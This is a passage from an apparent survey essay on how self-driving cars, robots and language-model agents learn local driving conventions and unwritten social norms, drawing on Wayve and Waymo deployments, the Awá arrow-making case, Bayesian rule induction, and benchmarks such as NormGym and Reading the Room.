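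The comparison with the separate network is hard to interpret because that network was of a different type and had no German training data, so either difference could explain its poor results. A fairer comparison would have trained the same kind of network on German recordings and then adjusted all of it on the small local sample. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether separating archetype from culture works better than ordinary fine-tuning.

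Some of the reported numbers also look like mistakes. The refitted model has the same errors in one Chinese and one American example, 0.0054 for forward acceleration and 0.0117 for sideways acceleration. The separate network's forward error, 0.0532, is also the same in both. In the results for the full datasets, forward speed and forward acceleration have identical errors even though they are different quantities. Both errors are 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ in China and 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the United States. The sideways figures repeat in the same way. Copying errors seem more likely than coincidence, so these values are weak evidence. The errors in time to collision don't repeat, which is another reason to give them more weight.

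All three countries drive on the right, so the tests don't show whether the car could adapt to Britain or Japan, where it would have to learn a different equilibrium in which everyone drives on the left. Twelve weights on the consequences of an action might not be enough for that, since goals alone don't determine which side of the road to drive on.

For a cleaner test, researchers would record similar motorways in several cities in each country, in the same year and with the same equipment. They would compare drivers only in matched situations, such as when a car is travelling at 60 mph beside a 30-metre gap in the next lane. If drivers in Munich differed from those in Hamburg as much as from those in Shanghai, country would explain very little of the variation in driving.

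Researchers would then try leaving the same network unchanged, refitting the weights, retraining all of it, and starting from nothing, all with the same small sample. Refitting the German weights on a congested German motorway would also help. If the errors fell as much as they did in China, the weights would mostly be adjusting to congestion. Finally, the model would have to drive among people who can respond to it, for example by braking for a badly judged merge or sounding their horns.

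### One model for many countries

Wayve, a British company that licenses driving software to carmakers, trains one large model on driving from many countries and expects it to learn both general skill and local style, without separating the two. The model doesn't use detailed maps prepared in advance.

Wayve began in Britain and expanded to the United States in October 2024. James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, reports that the company added 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks. According to Wayve, performance then approached its British level in cities and on highways. The model had learned to read American signs, turn right on red, merge onto freeways and turn left across oncoming traffic. Some of this is law, but merging and turning across traffic also require knowing what gap other drivers will accept.

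EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that, with no American data, the model did worse in the US than at home. Its performance improved fivefold after the first 100 hours of data and 40-fold after a further 400 hours, though it is unclear whether the 40-fold improvement is relative to the original level or the level after 100 hours.

Neither account specifies what these figures measure. Suppose it was the distance between interventions by the person supervising the car. A 40-fold improvement could then mean going from one intervention every half mile to one every 20 miles, or from one every 50 miles to one every 2,000. The first car would be exhausting to supervise, while the second would be much closer to driving unsupervised. Wayve's performance in Britain, which the American results approached, is equally unclear.

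James also reports, again without naming the measure, that early results in Germany were three times as good as Wayve's first results in the United States. Training on British, American and German data together improved performance in every region more than training on local data alone. If so, data from one country helps with driving in another, which supports the idea of a shared archetype even though the model does not keep it separate.

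In 2025 Wayve tested a single driving model in 90 cities across Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining it for any region. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the cars drove for more than 10,000 hours with a supervisor on board, about half of that time in dense urban areas. The company had never tested in 62% of the cities before. For 47% it had only sparse data from carmakers and other outside sources, and for 14%, or about 13 cities, it had none. The tour later grew to more than 500 cities, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor.

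The pension fund calls this "zero-shot" driving, meaning that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for a city before driving there. The model may still have trained on data from the country, since the fund says Wayve's training data span more than 70 countries. In a set of slides, Wayve lists Minato as a city with no data, but Minato is a central ward of Tokyo, where Wayve bases one of its data-collection fleets. A model trained on data from the neighbouring wards has probably learned most of what is distinctive about driving in Minato.

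EVMagz also describes Wayve's start in Japan as zero-shot, with successful drives from the first day. Japan and Britain both drive on the left, so the British model already kept to the correct side of the road. The United States was a harder test, and the model's performance fell there at first.

Wayve's account of the tour omits how often supervisors took over, how the company chose its routes, what counted as a success, and how local drivers reacted. The tour is reasonable evidence that general driving skill transfers across countries, because a model without that skill could hardly have driven 10,000 hours in unfamiliar places, even with help. It is much weaker evidence about local conventions, because a car can get through a city without a crash while hesitating at every junction and annoying the drivers behind it.

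One model can probably learn many conventions, though. Agents trained with equal numbers of left-keepers and right-keepers could not tell which group they had met, but a car can see road signs, lane markings and parked cars before it meets any traffic, and these usually reveal which country it is in. A large enough model can learn to keep left in scenes that look British and right in scenes that look American. This should work less well for a habit found in only one town if its streets look like those of the next town.

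### Learning to drive like San Franciscans

Waymo was trying to learn local habits years earlier. In 2021, its *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* described how its models had picked up many small details that helped its cars "drive like locals" in San Francisco.

It gave two examples. The best place to wait before a turn varies by junction, so the car chose its position from its own experience and from watching where other drivers waited. The models had also learned that San Franciscans often drive slightly slower up steep hills, and the car did the same when traffic allowed. Waiting in the expected place is plausibly a convention, since it lets other drivers guess where the car is going. Driving slowly uphill may only be a shared response to not seeing over the top, but a car that matches the speed of traffic is still easier to drive near.

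Waymo did not publish measurements of either habit or test whether copying them helped. It also had far more data than a newcomer would. By then it had driven in San Francisco for more than a decade and was covering over 100,000 miles a week there. The account is a useful early description of what a car might learn locally, but it does not show how quickly a car could learn it elsewhere.

### London and Tokyo in 2026

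Waymo had run its driverless service only in American cities, where traffic keeps right, but traffic in London and Tokyo keeps left. Waymo (2025) said it intended to offer driverless rides to Londoners in 2026. According to Just Auto's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London*, people began driving its cars there manually in December 2025.

Waymo (2026) reported that by April, local professionals had driven tens of thousands of miles this way. The company used the recordings to train its software in a simulated London, then let the software drive on real streets with trained specialists at the wheel. Observationally augmented self-play also uses a little observation to guide a lot of practice in simulation. In its post, Waymo does not explain how it made the simulated Londoners behave like real ones.

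In Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, described some of what the cars had to learn. Sirens sound slightly different in each city, and flashing and solid lights can have different meanings. If the car can't determine whether somebody signalling to it has the authority to wave it through a red light, it can sometimes send the question to a remote operator. Passengers have local habits as well. Panigrahi noticed that at one pub, some people wanted to get out at the door and others a block away, depending on the time of day.

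Uber and Wayve's robotaxis were the first to carry paying passengers in London, on 3 September 2026. CBS News reported 15 cars in *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026), while Kersley reported 12 in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026). Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that London had more than ten times as many cyclists, pedestrians and roadworks as cities like San Francisco. A car that waited for every pedestrian near a kerb to move away might make little progress there.

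Each of these cars still had a driver. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had licensed them as private hire vehicles, which meant a person had to sit in the driver's seat, be ready to take over and remain legally responsible for the journey (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Since 15 May, Britain has had a separate permit scheme that allows driverless trials, but in early September no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage. An Uber executive told the Associated Press that it was unclear how long approval to remove the driver would take (*Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026).

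So the presence of a driver doesn't by itself show that the software could not cope. Kersley mentions technical problems among the reasons for the delay, along with conflicts inside TfL and at City Hall. A driverless permit for London also needs TfL's consent. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, the London Assembly Transport Committee complained that TfL had not said when it would publish guidance on how it would decide.

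In Tokyo, crew members from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have driven Waymo's cars since April 2025 to collect local data. Waymo (2026) wrote in March that its software was by then driving the cars while these crew members sat behind the wheel. In September, Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* announced plans to offer driverless rides with Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO, subject to government approval and further testing. The fleet would eventually grow to around 100 vehicles. Toyota said in October that it would launch driverless taxis in Japan with Waymo in 2027, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Toyota, Waymo to start driverless taxi operations in Japan* (2026).

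Uber, Wayve and Nissan planned a smaller start in the city, with a pilot due in late 2026 and a trained safety operator in each car at first, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Wayve, and Nissan are bringing robotaxis to Tokyo*. AutoTechInsight's *Uber Japan signs Hinomaru Kotsu for Tokyo robo-taxi pilot* reports that the taxi operator Hinomaru Kotsu would manage the fleet.

| City | Companies | Stage in autumn 2026 | Person at the wheel |
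|---|---|---|---|
| London | Uber and Wayve | Paying passengers since 3 September | Yes |
| London | Waymo | Testing | Yes |
| Tokyo | Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO | Testing, with driverless rides planned for 2027 | Yes |
| Tokyo | Uber, Wayve and Nissan | Pilot planned for late 2026 | Yes, at first |

A supervisor in the driver's seat makes these services safer, but also makes it harder to judge how well the software has adapted. A supervisor who brakes early may prevent a misunderstanding that would have shown what the car had yet to learn. Other road users can also see the supervisor and may expect a nod or a wave. They may behave differently once the seat is empty, so some of what the car has learned about them may no longer apply.

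The London Assembly Transport Committee doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads. In April, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, over 170 million driverless miles in the US. Some of the reasons should apply anywhere, since the sensors still cover every direction and the software doesn't get tired. But the figure compares Waymo with American drivers, and British drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile, so an equally safe car would have a smaller advantage in London. The committee also heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres. A car that drives well but misjudges what the people around it are about to do would be expected to behave this way, though poor perception could equally be the cause.

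Residents of Shoreditch, in east London, complained that Waymo's cars kept reversing down a narrow residential street during overnight tests, Koopman reports. Panigrahi said that the cars were collecting data, that a real service would not send so many down one small street, and that they now had enough data to avoid it. Waymo learned what the residents would put up with from their complaints. It probably would not have learned this from more recordings of ordinary traffic, because ordinary drivers rarely reverse down the same street all night.

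## Inferring unwritten rules from compliance and punishment

A recording of traffic can show that something is rare, but not that it is unacceptable. Few drivers open their windows in January, for example, but nobody minds when they do. Waymo learned from residents' complaints that reversing down a Shoreditch street all night was unacceptable.

Common behaviour is just as ambiguous. Suppose a hospital robot notices that nearly all the nurses on a ward walk on the left of the corridor, clean their hands at each doorway and carry a blue pen. They may walk on the left because trolleys block the right, and the pens may have come free with a delivery. They clean their hands because colleagues would object if they didn't. A robot that only counted these behaviours would treat all three alike. Counting works better for a pure convention, since a newcomer gains by matching the others whatever their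 reasons.

### Dark feathers and warm arrows

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, ask what an AI system would learn by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, make arrows. The men spend four or more hours a day on this. They use only dark feathers, smoke the feathers as well as the wood, and keep the finished arrows warm. They also make far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows, and the men used nine. A system that inferred the goal of this work would probably settle on hunting, and would stop smoking the feathers.

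The best evidence that the group's arrow-making habits are norms is the treatment of one man who uses brightly coloured feathers and makes arrows 2.3 metres long, when the usual length is 1.4 to 1.7 metres. The others mock him, which suggests that at least some of the habits are norms, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. It is harder to say which habits are norms, because his arrows differ in both length and colour, and the villagers may have had other reasons to avoid him. The evidence that keeping arrows warm is a norm is weaker still, because the account mentions nobody who let his arrows go cold.

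Normative competence is the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces, and to act on them. Li and colleagues break it down into noticing a sanction, tracing it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjusting one's own behaviour, including how one reacts to others. Among the Awá, noticing the mockery is easy and tracing it to a particular habit is hard. (Whether a norm deserves compliance is a separate matter.)

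### Why groups enforce silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "important" if one person's compliance directly benefits others, and "silly" if it doesn't. They stress that silly rules are not silly to the people who follow them. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. A dress code is usually both arbitrary and silly, but an arbitrary rule can also be important. The choice between driving on the left or the right is arbitrary, but a driver who keeps to the local side protects everyone else.

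People enforce some rules that protect nobody. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that these "silly rules" help members of a group find out whether its important rules will be enforced. In their simulations, each group has 100 members, some of whom punish violations. Each encounter has a bystander, and a potential rule-breaker complies only if that bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the true proportion of punishers, and they leave if they think it is too low.

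Suppose 60% of members are punishers. Someone whose experience amounts to 30 encounters with punishers and 20 with others will lower their estimate only from 60% to 59% after meeting one more non-punisher. Someone with the same estimate but only two encounters' worth of experience will lower it to 40%, and may leave a group that is worth staying in. Silly rules give this person more chances to see who punishes, and no one is harmed if a violation goes unpunished.

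The researchers tested this by making members unsure what proportion of the group were punishers. When nine in ten encounters involved silly rules, and signaling a readiness to punish was only a small burden, about 75% of the groups survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, even the groups that survived lost most of their members. When only 40% of members were punishers, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But if members were already confident about the proportion, silly rules were just a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports a related benefit for agents that learn by reinforcement.

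A robot therefore can't dismiss a rule because it seems pointless, but it should still try to tell important rules from silly ones. Important rules are less likely to differ between places without a reason. A robot that moves to another hospital should expect staff there to keep fire doors clear too, but it may have to relearn who greets whom. The distinction also matters when a robot can't follow every rule. A robot rushing a defibrillator down a corridor should skip the greetings but still avoid the patients. Sanctions alone may not teach a robot which rules are important, because a group can enforce both kinds equally strictly.

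Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether machines could weaken a group's norms by ignoring the silly ones, but they leave the question open. If half the cars on a motorway were self-driving and never reacted to a breach of etiquette, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about the rule.

### What people give up

A newcomer can learn a good deal about local rules by watching people, even when no one is punished, if it considers what they want as well as what they do. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that do this in a simulated orchard beside a river. The agents eat apples for reward, and the apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A learner assumes that the others are pursuing their own interests while following a shared set of rules, and infers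 those rules from their behavior.

1. It starts with a list of 68 candidate rules, such as "don't take apples from someone else's land" and "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it". It gives each a probability of 5%.
2. For each candidate, it plans what the others would do if they were following that rule.
3. It watches what they actually do, and updates its belief in each rule with Bayes' rule:

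P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

4. Once its belief in a rule reaches 95%, it obeys that rule.

The middle term, P(action | rule), is the likelihood. The learner takes it to be proportional to e^*Q*, where *Q* is how much the action is worth to the person who takes it, minus the penalty for breaking any rule. Under this assumption, people usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest *Q*.

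As an example, suppose a robot starts work in a workshop where people walk from the storeroom to the car park. The direct route crosses a yellow patch of floor, and the left-hand door is nearer the car park than the right-hand one. The robot considers two candidate rules:

- **Rule A:** nobody may walk on the yellow patch.
- **Rule B:** everybody must leave by the left-hand door.

Crossing the patch saves 1 unit of effort, using the left-hand door saves 3 units, and breaking a rule carries a penalty of 3 units. A person would go round the patch 27% of the time without rule A and 88% of the time with it, because the penalty makes going round better by 2 units. Seeing someone take the detour therefore multiplies the odds that rule A exists by about 3.3. People would use the left-hand door 95% of the time without rule B and 99.8% of the time with it, so seeing someone use that door multiplies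 the odds that rule B exists by only 1.05.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments. The last two rows of the table show what sanctions would add, assuming colleagues shout at 60% of the people who cross the patch if rule A exists and at 2% if it doesn't.

| What the robot has seen | Belief in rule A | Belief in rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| Five people go round the patch and leave by the left-hand door | 95% | 6% |
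| A sixth crosses the patch and leaves by the left-hand door | 76% | 6% |
| The same, and colleagues shout at the sixth person for crossing | 99% | 6% |
| The same, but nobody reacts to the crossing | 57% | 6% |

The first five people went round the patch and used the nearer door every time, so frequency cannot explain why the robot infers a rule only about the patch. It does so because going round the patch took extra effort, while using the nearer door did not. If the robot had no information about how others reacted, the sixth person's violation would count against the rule. But because shouting followed, the violation is better evidence for the rule than another detour would have been.

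In the orchard, the learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. When the agents followed five rules, it learned 83% of them on average. Methods that learn norms by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it inferred were real, so it ended up with about four real rules and about nine false ones. Watching for longer lowered the share that were real. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the inferred rules were real, though the learner had found only 25% of the real rules.

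Some of the extra rules were harmless. If a cleaner must act when the river is 30% dirty, they must also act at 35%, but the learner counted these as two rules because it updated its belief in each separately. Others came from situations that the agents avoided for unrelated reasons. For example, regular cleaning kept the river from getting more than 55% dirty, so the learner inferred that nobody may move when it is dirtier than that. The robot in the workshop could make a similar mistake. If the right-hand door is locked and the robot doesn't know it, nobody will use that door, and after 128 people the robot's belief in rule B will pass 95%.

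The learner also missed a real rule, that farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed. The learner counted their failures as evidence against the rule, so its belief in the rule was still only 40% at the end.

However, the learner picked up some prohibitions quickly. The foreigners Bicchieri describes struggle with prohibitions because they never see the forbidden act, but a learner with a model of what people want can treat each time a hungry agent walks past a ripe apple as evidence of a rule.

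### Looking for a norm at all

The method needs a list of candidate rules that includes the right one, and nobody can write such a list for a care home. Language models might help because they can propose rules in ordinary words. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested eight models on 38 invented group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word. Each model reads the conversation and writes the next message. Nobody gets punished, so the model can infer the norm only from how the others behave.

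When asked only to reply, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of chats on average. A hint that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant raised this to 46.1%, but the effect varied widely. Claude Fable 5 went from 47.4% to 81.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.8% to 84.2%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. The Gemini result is harder to interpret because Winiarek and colleagues used one Gemini model to help select the chats and another to grade the replies. Even so, the two strongest models could evidently infer most of these norms, and often failed without the hint because they weren't looking for them.

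### Fifty invented norms

In NormGym, Li and colleagues' set of grid worlds, models can't fail for that reason. After every step, they have to write down their best guess at the norm and their confidence in it. The norms are also new to them, unlike the etiquette in *NormAct*.

The newcomer enters a community of simulated agents who wear orange, green or blue shirts. Each agent has errands to run, such as ordering at a counter and then leaving. Breaking the norm is physically possible, but whoever does so gets a red X visible to everyone for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the points from both goals.

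The 200 steps of learning always take place in the café. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see violations and their consequences without committing any. It then uses its final guess in six test episodes, three in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

The main measure is joint success, which means completing both goals without any violations. As in *NormAct*, measuring compliance alone would give a high score to an agent that did nothing, and some agents did learn to stand still. The researchers trained reinforcement-learning agents from scratch for a million steps on each norm. The better of the two designs achieved joint success in only 12.7% of café episodes. Both designs waited on about 55% of steps, and in roughly a fifth of episodes they only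 waited.

The 50 norms fall into four families. The table gives joint success in the café.

| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
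| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0%, and none of the four smaller open models scored above 3.3%. The scores fell only slightly in unfamiliar places, to 51.3% for Opus 5 and 40.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so when these models succeeded, they had usually learned something more general than a route through the café. The gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was largest in the coordination family, where it could follow a strange queue well when told about it but rarely inferred the queue's shape by watching.

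The human column gives the best result for each norm, not an average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each one. Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. These figures show that they were, but they don't show that a typical person would beat Opus 5. The table also leaves out newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which Chirra and colleagues tested in *Overcooked*, so 55.3% may no longer be the best score available.

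### The 173 moves that changed nothing

The stronger models improved their guesses quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although they kept breaking the norm and getting red marks. Li and colleagues found that a model's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. People who played the game said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and their own experience.

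In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must stay more than six squares away from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Every violation in NormGym gets a red mark, but between steps 40 and 96 other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none were marked. Any one of those moves was enough to refute the guess. The model gave it up only at step 96, when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

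The set-up may have contributed to this. The model's record of recent steps included the newcomer's penalties, but for the other agents it included only their positions. The prompt also described the newcomer's penalties in words, in addition to the marks in the picture. The record covered just ten steps, plus a few earlier ones with penalties, so most of the 173 moves were no longer in it by the end. But at about three such moves per step, it would have contained around 30 counterexamples at any time. Describing every agent's penalties in the same words would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

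The models also inferred too many rules, as the learner in the orchard did. In Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the rules were spurious, meaning the real norm neither specified nor implied them. Another 29% only repeated the instructions. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Such additions don't necessarily lower the score, because an agent can avoid a few extra squares and still finish its errand. They would matter more in a busy building, where a robot that kept out of areas open to everyone would be slow and often in the way.

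Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it had no joint successes. The best result, seven joint successes in 51 episodes (13.7%), came from teaching it both to choose permissible actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Training on the judgements alone raised the model's accuracy at judging from 53% to 80%, but it still had no joint successes in the full game. Its guesses about the norm also remained almost unaffected by what other agents did. A larger model might benefit more, since this one completed less than half of its errands even after training.

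### A debate with a hidden entry rule

NormGym puts a red mark on each violation, but people often show disapproval by not responding. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built this into a debate among language models. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, has to answer difficult exam questions. Two other agents, both running GPT-5 Nano, share their answers and reasoning with it only if its messages follow a hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

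The 48 norms include using a lightning-bolt emoji, beginning with the invented word "gramblix" and writing "drendal" instead of "and". The newcomer mostly watches during the first of 50 questions and takes part more as the debate goes on. It has a good reason to learn the norm, because access to the others' reasoning makes its answers more accurate.

Giving the newcomer a record of its last ten debates was not enough. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, and even a Claude Sonnet model with this kind of memory mostly failed to follow the norm. Wynn and colleagues therefore added what they call a normative module, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four versions:

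- **Direct Edit** rewrites the message to fit the patterns in past conversations, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first describes the norm in words, then edits the message to follow it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages from the established agents with newcomer messages that got no response.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be, and how strongly that agent is enforcing it.

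All four modules could help, but the results depended heavily on the model inside the module. With Infer + Edit, the newcomer followed the norm 63% of the time when the module used Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. The modules worked best with norms that required adding a symbol or phrase, and worst with those that required using a word an exact number of times.

Direct Edit did best overall, at 61%, although it never infers the rule. It may simply have made the messages look like the examples. One comparison suggests that the modules were not learning rules in any general way. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but began them with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the norm.

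### Copying the noise

Wynn and colleagues tested whether the modules could pick out the norm by giving individual agents habits that nobody enforced. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but some messages also contained a star, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every response must contain all four. Copying incidental behaviour along with what a norm requires is called over-imitation. Modules that followed the norm better tended to over-imitate more. The two modules that took sanctions into account still over-imitated, but somewhat less.

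Over-imitation is also hard to correct, because a newcomer that includes all four items gets a full reply every time and never learns that three of them are unnecessary. To learn this, it would have to leave an item out and see whether it still gets a reply, and it would get none if it left out the necessary one.

Children over-imitate too, apparently because they take an adult's odd action to be the proper way of doing something. But Wynn and colleagues cite research showing that children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside. The researchers tested whether the models would also copy less by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied the sonnet might have no room left for an answer. Although the models had been given the limit, accuracy and norm-following both dropped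 steeply for nearly all of them. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half.

In NormGym, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms. It failed on the other two, both about forbidden doors, and in one of these it mistook the pauses for a sign of rules about queuing and giving way.

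| | NormGym's test | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B |
| Sanction | Immediate red mark on any violator | "No response" to the newcomer |
| Can the newcomer see others break the norm? | Yes | No, the others always comply |
| What counts as a failure | Breaking the norm or missing a goal | Copying any irrelevant habit |

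GPT-5.6 Sol is probably a much stronger model than those inside the modules, and it had clearer evidence. Its test was also easier, because the researchers chose norms it had already mastered. NormGym could also give full marks to a model that left by the same door as everyone else for no reason, whereas Wynn and colleagues would have counted that as over-imitation.

The instructions may explain some of the copying in the debate. Direct Edit's prompt includes an instruction to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, which is close to an instruction to over-imitate. But the Contrastive module over-imitated too, even though its instruction is to find the smallest rule that explains the evidence. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate would help show whether the model or the set-up matters more. Opus 5's many spurious rules suggest that a stronger model would not remove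 the problem entirely.

### Frowns, delays and silence

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities are messier than theirs, where the norm never changes and every violation gets an immediate, public mark. The newcomer also receives everyone's exact position. A physical robot would first have to recognise a sanction from its cameras and microphones. People often express disapproval through silence or avoidance, and a robot may not notice when a nurse stops holding the door for it. Loud signals can also be ambiguous, since a driver who honks may be objecting to the robotaxi in front, a cyclist or the traffic lights.

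Rules are harder to rule out when some violations go unpunished. NormGym marks every violation, so a single unmarked move that would break a supposed rule refutes it. Suppose instead that people react to only one violation in ten. A robot that started at even odds would have to see 28 supposed violations in a row pass without a reaction to be 95% sure that there was no rule. People may also react less to a robot than to a colleague because they don't expect it to understand, or they may complain to its owner instead.

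When people complain to a robot's owner, the complaint reaches the robot late. If a care-home manager passes one on the next morning, the robot has to work out which of the previous day's movements caused it. Specific complaints are easier to learn from. The residents of Shoreditch said what was bothering them, which gave Waymo much more to go on than "Your car is a nuisance" would have.

The tested models learned best from their own violations, which is the riskiest way for a physical robot to learn. The penalty for a violation is 20 points in NormGym and a missed reply in the debate, but a robot's mistakes affect other people. A care robot could reasonably learn from one scolding that nobody parks beside a certain resident's chair, but it would be too dangerous for a self-driving car to learn to stay behind stopped school buses by passing a few.

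## Adapting to one partner during shared work

A care robot can learn from a scolding what everyone in the home expects, but to help a nurse make beds, it has to learn how that nurse works, such as which side they start on and whether they want the pillows handed over or left on a chair. The nurse on the next shift may do it differently, and neither way is wrong. People also have to learn how their partners work. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* reports that pairs improve with familiarity even in delicate work, where they coordinate by feeling each other's forces and movements.

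Some of these habits are conventions, which depend on what the robot does. The nurse leaves the pillows to the robot because the robot fetches them, and would fetch them if the robot didn't. A robot that changes its behaviour may therefore disrupt the division of work. Other habits, such as a left-handed nurse reaching with the left hand, don't depend on the robot and won't change if it behaves differently.

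### Teamwork without a plan

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing beforehand on how to do it. They called this ad hoc teamwork. In their example, somebody falls off a bicycle in a park in a foreign country and several strangers rush to help. They all have the same goal, but nobody knows who has a phone or first aid training, and they may not share a language.

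The designer of one robot can't reprogram its teammates, so Stone and colleagues propose a test of the individual robot. An evaluator removes a random member from a team that can already do the task, then records the team's score with robot A as the replacement and again with robot B. The robot with the higher total over many tasks and teams is the better ad hoc teammate. Cross-play usually pairs agents from a single training method, but the teammates in this test can come from anywhere. A robot that had trained with many different partners might do well without learning anything about its current team, though it should do better if it also learns.

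### Recognising a type of partner

A robot can learn quickly about a new partner who resembles one it has already met. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2017) based an algorithm called PLASTIC on this idea in *Making Friends on the Fly*.

1. Before meeting the new partner, the robot builds a library of models, one for each past partner. Each model gives the probability of every action in a given situation. Engineers can also write models by hand.
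2. The robot starts by giving every model the same weight.
3. It simulates many possible futures, drawing a model for each one according to the weights, and takes the action that does best on average.
4. It watches what the partner does, adjusts the weights and plans again.

Suppose a robot's library has two models of how a fitter shares the job of fetching the spanner. In the "roles" model, the fitter never fetches. In the "nearest" model, a fitter who stands nearer the toolbox fetches 80% of the time. After each action, PLASTIC updates every model's weight as follows:

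new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (1 − *P*))

Here *P* is the probability the model assigned to the partner's action, 1 − *P* is the model's loss, and η is at most ½. The algorithm then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose η is ½ and the fitter stays at the bench despite being nearer the toolbox. The roles model gave this a probability of 1, so its weight remains 0.5. The nearest model gave it 0.2, so its weight falls to 0.5 × (1 − ½ × 0.8), or 0.3. After rescaling, the roles model has 62.5% of the weight. The table continues the example over five occasions and compares PLASTIC with Bayes' rule.

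| What the fitter does | Weight of "roles", PLASTIC | Weight of "roles", Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Stays at the bench | 63% | 83% |
| Stays at the bench | 74% | 96% |
| Fetches the spanner | 61% | 0% |
| Stays at the bench | 72% | 0% |
| Stays at the bench | 81% | 0% |

The fitter may have fetched the spanner the third time only because the robot was slow. Bayes' rule permanently eliminates the roles model anyway, because that model gave fetching a probability of zero. In PLASTIC, a wrong prediction can at most halve a model's weight before rescaling, so a good model can recover, but learning is slower when the model is right. A designer could also keep Bayes' rule and allow for slips. If the roles model gave fetching a 1% chance, the sequence would end at 88%.

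Barrett and colleagues write that their update is guaranteed to find the true model if the library contains it, but the guarantee can fail when a partner's behaviour varies. Suppose a fitter fetches on 70% of occasions, at random. A model that predicts a 70% chance of fetching has an average loss of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while a model that predicts fetching every time has an average loss of 0.3. The wrong model therefore gains weight, and the robot will be unprepared on the 30% of occasions when the fitter does not fetch.

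### A partner who fits no model

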